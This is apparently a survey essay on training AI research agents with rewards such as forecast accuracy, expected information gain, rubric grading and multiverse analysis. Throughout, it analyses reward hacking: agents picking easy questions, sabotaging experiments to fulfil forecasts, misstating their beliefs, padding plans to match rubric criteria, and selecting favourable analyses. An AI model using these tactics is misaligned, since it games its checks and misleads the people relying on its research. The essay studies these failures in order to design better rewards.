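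Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because when the actual change was 1 standard deviation, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions less extreme than the results. For a proper scoring rule, the relevant measure is the average actual change after a given prediction. Dividing the R² of 0.49 by 0.61 gives 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. Its predictions were therefore slightly too extreme. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models.

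These forecasters had no record of earlier experiments on the task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records help. The researchers define a research world model as a language model that predicts the gain from a proposed change, given a description of the experimental set-up. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine set-ups, covering the initial training of language models, later training in mathematics and coding, and faster ways of running a finished model. The experiments took about 172,000 processor-hours.

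Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, to measure how well Claude Opus 5 ranked changes it hadn't seen. Across five set-ups, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. Two simple statistical methods, nearest-neighbour averaging and ridge regression, averaged 0.56 and 0.60 with the same records, so they outperformed the frontier model only when it had no records.

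Records from other set-ups helped less. They raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of five, where the simple methods fell to 0.36 and 0.25. One proposed change involved Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Nearest-neighbour averaging predicted a gain of 0.018 because similar changes had mostly helped in other set-ups. But this set-up already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Without seeing any records, Opus 5 had predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035.

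Wang and colleagues then used the forecaster in an automated research loop. In each of eight rounds, it chose three of 16 new proposals to run. The best improvement after 24 experiments was 15.8% larger with 244 records from the same set-up than with none, and 11.6% larger with 244 records from other set-ups. These figures are averages of five trials on one small language model. Because they compare forecasters with and without records, they don't measure how much the forecaster itself improved the loop. A simpler test, with three picks from 16 proposals for the same model, gives some idea of that. Random picks fell short of the best proposal by 0.0132 on average, the forecaster without records by 0.0028, and the forecaster with records by 0.0007.

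### Predictions in other sciences

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test outside machine learning. Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version whose findings have been altered. Neuroscientists picked the version they thought was real, and a language model's choice was the version whose text was more predictable to the model. The models beat the experts, and BrainGPT, a model tuned on neuroscience papers, did better still. Models were also more accurate when they were more confident.

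Wen and colleagues object that this task is easy, since even a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, scores above 80%. Both versions also come from a finished abstract, so the background and methods may contain clues about which finding belongs there. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. This shows that success doesn't require reading an abstract in anything like the way a scientist would, though it doesn't prove that the models used trivial cues.

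Later results were mixed. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 prediction tasks from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. A reward based on the Brier score would heavily penalise confidence that is unrelated to accuracy, but it can teach the models better judgment only if the description of the experiment indicates which outcomes are predictable.

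### How a forecaster can look better than it is

The result may already be in the model's training data. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by using ideas from after GPT-4.1's cut-off date and limiting the search tool to earlier papers. Mule and colleagues' main test guards against it less well because its ideas come from the same years as the training pairs, and Qwen3 and GPT-5 could have been trained on many of the papers. Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments, so the exact scores were new, but the tasks were old public competitions whose winning tricks people have discussed online. Results can also leak through the descriptions, since language models usually write them from papers that report the outcome. Mule and colleagues checked their test descriptions by hand and removed leftover mentions of results.

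Published results are also a selected sample. Researchers rarely write a paper about a method that lost to its baseline, so a forecaster trained on papers sees few failures. Suppose new methods beat their baselines in 90% of papers but in only 30% of the projects that researchers start. A forecaster that learned to predict 0.9 would have an average Brier score of 0.57 on those projects, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. Equal optimism about every idea would cancel out within a GRPO group, but the forecaster would still have had little chance to learn what distinguishes the failures. This is why records that include unsuccessful runs, like Wang and colleagues', are so useful.

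Surface cues are harder to rule out. Wen and colleagues found that attaching a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not mislead their system, and that it did about as well whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tested 289 of the hundreds of other possible cues that a language model suggested. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a cue favoured the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. The system leaned towards complex and specialised ideas. That preference may sometimes be justified, but an idea generator could learn to add complexity for its own sake.

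Mule and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded one of their models for correct predictions. Its written reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Training against a forecaster

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and real results as rewards for training agents to solve data-science competitions. The predictions came from a copy of the agent's model that received no further training. An agent with 9 billion weights started at an average leaderboard percentile of 9.6 on new tasks. Training on real results raised this to 18.8, and training on predictions alone raised it to 16.1 using less than a third of the computing time.

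They then also graded about 10% of the groups with real runs. Comparing the two sets of scores let them correct the forecaster's systematic errors and give the real results more weight when its predictions were poor. The agent reached 21.6, still using less than a third of the computing time. Mixing in the real runs without these corrections gave 16.8.

Lin and colleagues found that a forecaster became less accurate as the model proposing ideas was trained. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, suggested changes to how language models are trained, and GPT-6 Sol predicted the gains using records of 100 real experiments. With those records fixed, the forecaster ordered 72% of pairs of proposals correctly at first, but only 37% after 128 training steps, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy fell because the proposer had moved towards ideas that the forecaster overrated. In one case, the forecaster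 wrongly expected a harmful change to help, and that change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one kind of model.

In the full method, Lin and colleagues paused training a few times to run the proposals that the forecaster rated highest, then added the results to its records. Accuracy at the end was 61%, and the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals. With 200 real experiments in total, the proposer's ideas improved standard language models on held-out tasks by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-6 Sol's own ideas improved them by 0.007, and the untrained proposer's ideas made them worse. They measured all of these differences with real experiments.

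It is less clear what a model gains from being rewarded for its own forecasts. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examined agents trained to predict what their environment would do next. Training with random rewards instead of accurate ones also helped, raising the agents' success rate over 64 attempts by 14.3% on a set of web tasks. So when a research agent improves after forecasting practice, some of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

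### What a reward for accuracy leaves out

In the restating study, an excellent forecaster might have predicted 240 errors with restated questions and 250 with the unrelated passage. But someone first had to think of including the passage, and that step took most of the judgment. Forecasting skill helps to choose between experiments that someone has already proposed, and only if the measured result is what matters.

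One of Bansal and colleagues' tasks was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column for the giver's username, where known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve results by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. A giver's username is presumably known mainly when somebody gave a pizza, so the column reveals the outcome. The forecast was accurate, but a reward based on predicted gains would have favoured an idea that is useless for judging new requests.

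An agent that chooses what to predict can also improve its score by choosing easy questions. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance. Lower scores are better, so training on them rewards the agent for proposing experiments whose results everyone already knows, such as checking whether a model trained on ten times as much data makes fewer errors. If the agent also runs the experiment, it can make its forecast come true, for instance by implementing a method carelessly after predicting that it will fail.

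A trainer can avoid the first problem by having someone else choose the questions, but then the agent doesn't learn from the reward how to choose them. Another option is to reward the agent only for beating a reference forecast, so that it gains nothing by predicting an obvious result. The agent could still earn a large reward by finding a question that the reference forecaster gets wrong and nobody needs answered, such as how an obscure setting affects one unimportant dataset.

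## Can an experimental design be scored before it is run?

Expected information gain and rubric rewards can both score an experimental design before anyone runs it. Expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, scores a design by how much the result is likely to reduce uncertainty. A reward for accurate forecasts can push an agent towards experiments with obvious results, but expected information gain scores those designs low because an obvious result reduces no uncertainty. The rubric reward, a newer method, checks a written plan against a list of criteria.

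### How much would the result teach?

Uncertainty here means entropy. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a design is

EIG = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)]

H(prior) is the entropy of the beliefs before the experiment, and H(posterior) is the entropy after a particular result has changed them. Nobody knows the result yet, so E averages over every result the design could produce, weighting each by its probability.

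Suppose explanations A and B are equally likely, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. A positive result raises the probability of A to 90%, and a negative result lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the test's expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

| Probability of A before the test | Chance of a positive result under A and B | Entropy before | Expected entropy after | Expected gain |
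|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.171 | 0.115 |

In the last row, someone who is already 95% sure of A runs the better test. The result will be positive 86% of the time, and a positive result only raises the probability of A to 99.4%.

An agent that reports its own beliefs can inflate this score. If it is 95% sure of A, it can raise its score from 0.115 to 0.53 bits by claiming to be only 50% sure. If it also exaggerates how decisive the test is, by claiming probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the score rises to 0.92 bits.

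A trainer could later use the Brier score to compare the agent's stated probabilities with the results. That would discourage big lies, but small ones would still benefit the agent, because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the misstatement while the information gain grows roughly in proportion to it. Calculating the probabilities from data, or taking them from a model that the agent can't influence, is safer.

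### What the calculation needs

The score also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. Suppose an agent planning the restating study considers only two explanations, that restating the question cuts errors from 300 to 240 or that it does nothing. Comparing answers with and without restating, on 1,000 problems each, then has an expected gain of about 0.76 bits. Adding the unrelated passage adds nothing to that gain, because both explanations predict the same result for it.

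Suppose the list contains the explanations "restating prevents misreading" and "any extra text helps". Both predict 240 errors with restated questions, so the design without the unrelated passage yields no information about which is right, while adding the passage yields about 0.76 bits. Adding the passage was the best decision in the study, and it scores higher here, but only because someone had already thought of the rival explanation and put it on the list.

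The calculation can also take a lot of computation. A standard method simulates results under many possible settings of the true model, then averages each result's probability over many other settings. With 1,000 of each, scoring one design takes a million probability calculations. That is manageable when an explanation is a short equation, but most research plans have no formula for how likely each result is. A language model could estimate those probabilities, but then the score would depend on stated beliefs again.

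The score also doesn't measure whether the question matters. Looking at a tossed coin, for example, provides one bit of information, almost twice as much as the better test in the table.

### Choosing experiments in simulated worlds

In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on stated beliefs by building ten simulated environments whose true models they knew. In one, an agent chooses when to count infections as a disease spreads, then predicts later counts. They scored each experiment the agent chose by comparing its expected information gain with the highest among 100 random designs.

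Of six language models, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments and also predicted well in several environments. Qwen2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments. Designing experiments and predicting results therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and rewarding a model for its forecasts might not train it to design experiments. All six models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

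*BoxingGym* tests only part of experimental design. The agent chooses settings for an experiment that someone else invented, and the score doesn't account for cost. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) used the benchmark but left out two environments in which a language model plays the human participants, because those environments test that model's implicit preferences rather than the discovery of a mechanism.

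Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true model. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposed equations that might explain the data. A separate program fitted the equations, calculated how probable each one was, and chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. On four sets of simulated tasks, including *BoxingGym*, the method made more accurate final predictions and recovered the exact equation more often than other language-model agents.

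Because the program calculates the probabilities, the agent can't cheat simply by claiming to be uncertain. But Yuh and colleagues used the score only to choose experiments, and an agent trained on it might find another way to cheat. It could propose contrived equations that fit all the existing data but predict different results for the next measurement, which would create uncertainty for the experiment to remove.

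Yuh and colleagues also point out that more data can't add a missing equation to the list. Their system therefore prompts the language model for new equations after each experiment, with information on where the current ones fit badly.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined an agent's failed attempts to work out the laws of enzyme reactions and found that the most common error was exploring too narrow a range of hypotheses. Their system, EpiCompass, gives credit for opening up new directions as well as for changing beliefs. On the enzyme tasks, it improved accuracy by up to 21% relative to the best alternative. However, a language model judges that credit qualitatively, so using it as a training reward would raise the same problems as using any other language-model judge.

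### Rewarding surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how far a result moves someone's beliefs. Its average over the results that person expects equals expected information gain. The surprise from the actual result can't be computed until the experiment is over, but this delay matters less when the experiment is a quick analysis of existing data.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used it in *AutoDiscovery* to guide a system that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. To measure belief, they asked GPT-4o several times whether the hypothesis was true, first without the results and then with them. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are "true" before the results and all 10 are "true" afterwards. By their formula, the average belief rises from 25% to 59%. Because the average crosses 50%, the system counts this as a surprise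 and becomes more likely to explore related hypotheses.

With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, *AutoDiscovery* found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. All the methods used the same reward, so this shows that the search worked well, but not that surprise was worth searching for.

In a human study of the reward, annotators with advanced science degrees found 67% of the hypotheses from the surprise-driven search surprising. The figure was 21% when the search used GPT-4o's ratings of usefulness, 15% with its ratings of interest, and 11% with its reports of whether it was surprised. Measuring a change in the model's beliefs therefore worked much better than asking it whether it was surprised.

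However, the annotators rated the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward the search had used. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how vague those two concepts are. Or surprising findings may have been no more valuable than the others.

Rewarding surprise may also reward mistakes, since a coding error can easily produce an unexpected result. Annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% of the implementations faithful, but errors could still be more common among the surprising results, which the reward selects.

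The search never updated GPT-4o's weights, so the model could not learn to claim ignorance. But it stated its beliefs without any memory of earlier findings, which had a similar effect. A follow-up paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), asked experts whether earlier findings gave evidence about the hypotheses that had surprised the system. The experts agreed that they did for 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

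They then showed the belief model, now GPT-5-mini, the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. The number of surprises fell by about 37.5%. They describe the surprises that disappeared as spurious, but this figure is a net change. The extra information removed 53.5% of the original surprises and added new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

Using the updated beliefs as the reward made little difference by itself. The search improved when it also skipped hypotheses that earlier findings were relevant to, favoured unfamiliar ones and removed duplicates. Together, these changes produced 31% more surprises under the updated beliefs. GPT-5-mini's beliefs were used both to filter hypotheses and to count surprises, so human experts need to check this gain.

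### Turning papers into rubrics

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used published papers to train a model to write research plans. Its rubric reward doesn't need probabilities. For each paper, a language model extracted a research goal, criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution. A second model kept the ten best criteria. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals, each from a different conference paper.

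The model in training, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the trained model's plans using the criteria and reference solution. This extra information is meant to make grading easier than planning, so that a model can usefully grade its own work.

To meet a criterion, the relevant part of the plan also had to satisfy seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. A plan that met seven of ten criteria would earn 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. Without the limit, training made plans much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion.

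Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is better overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
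| Which would probably lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a score from the model's own grader. The experts also judged 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. But the average rating rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the plans became more complicated even though efficiency was one of the seven guidelines.

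Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% figure for better outcomes is a prediction. The experts may have been as optimistic about untested ideas as Si and colleagues' reviewers were.

The reward stopped being useful fairly early in training, after about 120 steps. The frozen grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose with them. By then, the plans contained superfluous details that may have been inflating the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

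Even strong graders were noisy on individual plans. Agreement between the majority verdict of three leading models and the experts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the question gives away the criteria

A rubric reward is easy to earn if the goal already contains the criteria. Suppose the goal for the restating study specifies a test on at least 1,000 problems, and one criterion is that the plan uses that many. A model can meet that criterion by copying the requirement from the goal. A criterion requiring a comparison with equally long, unrelated text tests the model's judgment if the goal doesn't mention that comparison.

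Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, asked a language model whether each criterion in earlier datasets could be inferred from the question alone. The answer was yes for 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria, depending on the dataset. The two highest figures, 31.3% and 34.1%, came from the machine-learning and general-science sets that Goel and colleagues built.

To reduce this leakage, Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. They generated some candidate criteria from the question alone and others with access to the answer, then kept the ten that mattered most to the answer. The leakage rate in the resulting 20,000 examples was 3.7%.

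Some leakage is reasonable, because a plan should follow the instructions it receives. Trying to remove it can also produce bad criteria. For example, a criterion requiring the unrelated passage to be about gardening would only reward guessing what the original researchers did, because nobody could infer that topic from the goal. A low leakage rate shows that copying the question won't earn much reward, but not that the remaining criteria measure good design.

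Wang and colleagues trained one small model on their *PaperGym* data and another on an earlier dataset with 17.4% leakage. Language-model judges then scored plans from both models and from the untrained model. The model trained on *PaperGym* scored highest on 58.1% of questions, and the other trained model scored highest on 28.2%. The datasets differed in more than leakage, so the advantage could have other causes. No human experts judged these plans.

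Low leakage also didn't prevent reward hacking. The training in that comparison only taught the model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric. When Wang and colleagues added GRPO with the rubric as the reward, the model's win rate against its untrained version rose from 63.2% to 80.0% for novel insight but fell from 72.0% to 62.1% for scientific soundness. They found that the model had learned to write longer answers that matched more criteria. Nearly two-thirds of the criteria concerned the method and about a third concerned the experiments, which may also explain why novelty improved while soundness declined.

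### What each method misses in a bad design

The restating study could have gone wrong in several ways, and the two methods would notice different ones.

| Flaw | Expected information gain | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| No unrelated-passage condition | Falls only if "any extra text helps" is on the list | Falls only if a criterion asks for this kind of control |
| 50 problems instead of 1,000 | Falls from about 0.76 to 0.08 bits | Falls only if the grader considers sample size |
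| Vague instructions | Can't be calculated | Falls if the grader applies the guideline on detail |
| Unnecessary extra conditions | No penalty | Should fall, but Qwen3-30B judged efficiency poorly |
| A question that nobody needs answered | No penalty | No penalty, because the goal is given |

Expected information gain is better than a rubric for checking whether an experiment is large enough to distinguish between explanations. A grader can easily overlook this when a plan is well written. A rubric works on plans that nobody could turn into equations, and it can include practical and ethical requirements.

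Both methods can fail to notice that a control is missing. A rubric has an advantage here because its criteria can come from a paper whose researchers already knew which control they needed. A new question has no such paper, but a model trained on thousands of old questions might still learn to look for rival explanations. The experts' 72.5% preference for the trained model's plans on soundness is some evidence of this, since Goel and colleagues asked them to consider whether each plan checked for confounders and competing hypotheses.

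## How can an interpretation be rewarded when competent analysts disagree?

Even after a well-designed experiment, someone has to decide what the data show. In the restating study, this took little more than counting errors, but most datasets allow many reasonable analyses. Researchers measure how much the choice of analysis matters by running many-analysts studies, in which independent teams use the same data to answer the same question.

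### Same data, different answers

For *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same soccer records to test whether players with dark skin had higher odds of getting a red card than players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means equal odds for both groups. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor peer ratings of their work explained the differences.

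In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a larger study of this kind, using brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how seventy teams tested nine hypotheses, each a yes/no question about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to a feature of the task. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and this affected their results and conclusions.

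In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where such differences come from. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Of the 1,253 statistical models the teams ran, a little more than half showed no significant effect, about a quarter showed a negative one and 17% showed a positive one. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, making 89 conclusions in total. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in the other 12 that the data couldn't test it.

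Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions in detail and tested whether 107 common decisions explained the results. The research design explained only 2.6% of the variation in estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Since the teams worked from largely the same data, the remaining variation presumably came from rarer choices, unusual combinations of choices, or details that nobody recorded. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams also interpreted similar numbers differently.

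In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. The study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between those teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

### One chain of choices

Analysts of the immigration data face many choices with more than one reasonable answer, starting with which countries to keep. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined 20 of the 73 teams and found that five used the 13 countries from an earlier study, five included Eastern Europe, and three used every available country. A narrower sample makes the countries easier to compare but contains less variation in immigration.

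The analyst then decides which variables to adjust for, such as employment. If jobs attract immigrants and also change people's views on social policy, leaving out employment could create a false link between immigration and those views. But if immigration changes employment, adjusting for employment could remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The analyst can't tell from the survey data alone which is true.

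The last decision is which model to fit. Half of the 20 teams used two-way fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time after removing changes common to all countries. A quarter used a multilevel model, which can also draw on differences between countries. A country with consistently high immigration and low support for social policies could count as evidence in a multilevel model but would contribute almost nothing to a fixed-effects estimate.

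Three sets of countries, two sets of adjustments and two models make 12 possible analyses. With two measures of immigration and six survey questions about social policy, there are 144. An analyst who runs many of them and reports only the most favourable is analysing selectively, even if each analysis is defensible by itself.

Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' beliefs and their results, but Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau that did. Teams opposed to immigration tended to combine a smaller set of countries with a single survey question and the number of immigrants already in each country. Teams in favour more often measured changes in immigration and used a broader set of countries.

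### Were some of the analyses simply wrong?

Some disagreement among analysts comes from errors. Breznau and colleagues couldn't reproduce some findings because the teams' code contained mistakes or didn't match the intended model, and some of those teams' conclusions changed as a result. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the spread in many-analyst studies to three avoidable pitfalls. If errors cause much of the disagreement, careful analysts would differ less than the analysts in these studies did.

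In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses instead of one. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams with different answers could both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that their design imitates a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

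A trainer needs to know why analysts disagree, because coding mistakes deserve a penalty, while a vague question needs rewriting before it is used for training. The best evidence that some disagreement remains after removing both causes comes from AI analysts, because researchers can give thousands of them the same task and check every run.

### Thousands of AI analysts

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and specified exactly which quantity to estimate in each. The datasets were the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed on whether people who watch more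 TV news have policy views that fit their ideology better, with estimated effects ranging from negative to positive.

Fixing the quantity and screening out bad analyses therefore didn't remove the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from errors, since the auditor was itself a language model and sometimes missed that an analyst had confused the direction of an effect.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the analysts' instructions, or personas. Switching from a sceptical persona to one told to find supporting evidence by any means raised the share of "supported" conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme persona and 23% of runs with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas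 but didn't close it.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent ran 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral, the second told the agent that it believed immigration reduces support for social policies, and the third asked it to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
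|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select favourable results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, even when the share of its conclusions supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The difference came mostly from how it turned estimates into a conclusion. With the neutral prompt, its plans often included a rule, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. When it was told to select favourable results, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit criterion, and at least ten of those 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. A grader that checked only the estimates would have missed the problem. None of these agents were in training, but a reward for supported hypotheses would push a model in the same direction as the prompt to select favourable results.

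The choice of model matters too. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. Among the agents that chose autocorrelation, the median trend was +1.6% a year for those that used absolute values and −0.6% for those that used signed values. For trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in results. Dollar volume rose by about 6% a year and share volume fell by about 5%, so both answers could be correct.

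The agents explored fewer methods than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human finance teams measured relative changes. Gao and Xiao's wording of the task may have encouraged trend lines, however. Agreement between AI analysts may therefore come from shared habits. Memory can also affect results on well-known data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 86% of agent analyses of the soccer data found bias, compared with 76% of human ones, but Bertran and colleagues caught some agents in pilot runs recalling the published findings instead of analysing the data.

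### Reference answers and striking results

The simplest reward would compare a model's conclusion with a reference answer. If the reference answer for the immigration question were "reject", this reward would penalise 35 of the 89 human conclusions. Twelve of those 35 said that the data couldn't test the hypothesis, and they may have shown the best judgment.

Requiring a model to match published numbers would be stricter still. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents the written methods of the earlier immigration study but not its code, the agents reproduced at most about 1% of the coefficients exactly, though they matched the direction and significance of 69% to 78%. The immigration paper left out several details of how its authors prepared the data, such as how they handled people who didn't state their income. It also contained a misprint, so even a perfect analysis would not match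 one of the 72 coefficients.

Models can also learn to copy a reference without understanding it. After Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five highest-rated reports, the spread of estimates within some types of measure fell by 80% to 99%. But 87% of the agents that had counted dollar volume switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents apparently switched to imitate the reports, without an analytical reason.

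Rewarding large or surprising effects is worse, because it directly rewards selective analysis. Suppose the eight analyses in a GRPO group differ only in their analytic choices, and their estimates follow a bell curve. The largest estimate will average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, even though all eight agents saw the same data. The update would then reinforce whichever choices produced it. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes the same problem in human research, where searching many analyses for surprising results helps researchers publish but produces findings that rarely replicate.

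### Rewarding conclusions that hold up

A trainer could run all the reasonable analyses, which is called multiverse analysis, and reward a conclusion for holding across them. Gao and Xiao automated this by having one agent list the possible choices and another grade each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone saw results. Other agents ran a grid of combinations and checked the code. The survival rate is the share of these analyses that find an effect in the published direction with p < 0.05.

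Researchers tested ten published papers from a management journal. For one paper, 95% of the analyses found an effect in the same direction as the original, but only 3% were also statistically significant. A reward based on these rates would favour a cautious claim about the effect's direction over a confident claim that the effect exists, which would help discourage overclaiming.

The process cost a median of $56 per paper. One grid can score every answer to the same question about a dataset, so a thousand questions would cost $56,000. Building a separate grid for each of the 512,000 outputs in the modest training run described earlier would cost about $29 million.

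However, every analysis can support a conclusion that is wrong. If the restating study had left out the unrelated passage, every reasonable analysis would have attributed the effect to the restating. In another of Gao and Xiao's papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but only one of them passed a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

The score also depends on who writes the list of analyses. If five of ten analyses support a conclusion, adding 30 near-copies of those five raises the survival rate from 50% to 88%. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts similar analyses separately and can't include an analysis nobody proposed. A model in training should therefore have no influence over the list.

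### Rewarding honest uncertainty

A trainer could also have the model state how uncertain its conclusion is and reward it with a proper scoring rule. If sampling error and the choice of analysis add independent, equally large errors to the model's estimate, an ordinary 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error, will contain the truth 83% of the time. It would need to be 1.41 times as wide to reach 95%. The spread among the finance teams' estimates was about as large as their statistical uncertainty, so a correction of this size is realistic.

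A scoring rule needs a known outcome, and real datasets rarely have one. A trainer could instead ask the model to predict what other analysts would conclude. For the immigration study, a forecast that 26% of conclusions would support the hypothesis has a better average Brier score (0.19) than a forecast of zero (0.26). But this also teaches the model to predict analysts' mistakes and shared habits. If careless analyses cause much of the disagreement, the model will learn to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

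Simulated data avoids this because the trainer can plant an effect of known size and check whether the model's interval contains it. The reward should also penalise wide intervals, or the model could succeed by always giving a huge one. It is difficult to make simulated data as messy as real data, and a model could learn how the simulator behaves instead of how to judge evidence.

### Grading the choices

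A trainer could also ignore the conclusion and reward the model for making defensible choices. Analyses that reach opposite answers could then both receive full reward. But the model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every analysis passes, so this method is better at discouraging bad analyses than at picking the best of several good ones.

Grading is also hard to do well. Gao and Xiao's agents listed 1,857 options for the ten papers, and the grader rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three papers, it rejected a choice that the published main result relied on. The journal's reviewers may have missed a problem, or the grader may have been too strict. Gao and Xiao warn against treating such assessments as automatic verdicts.

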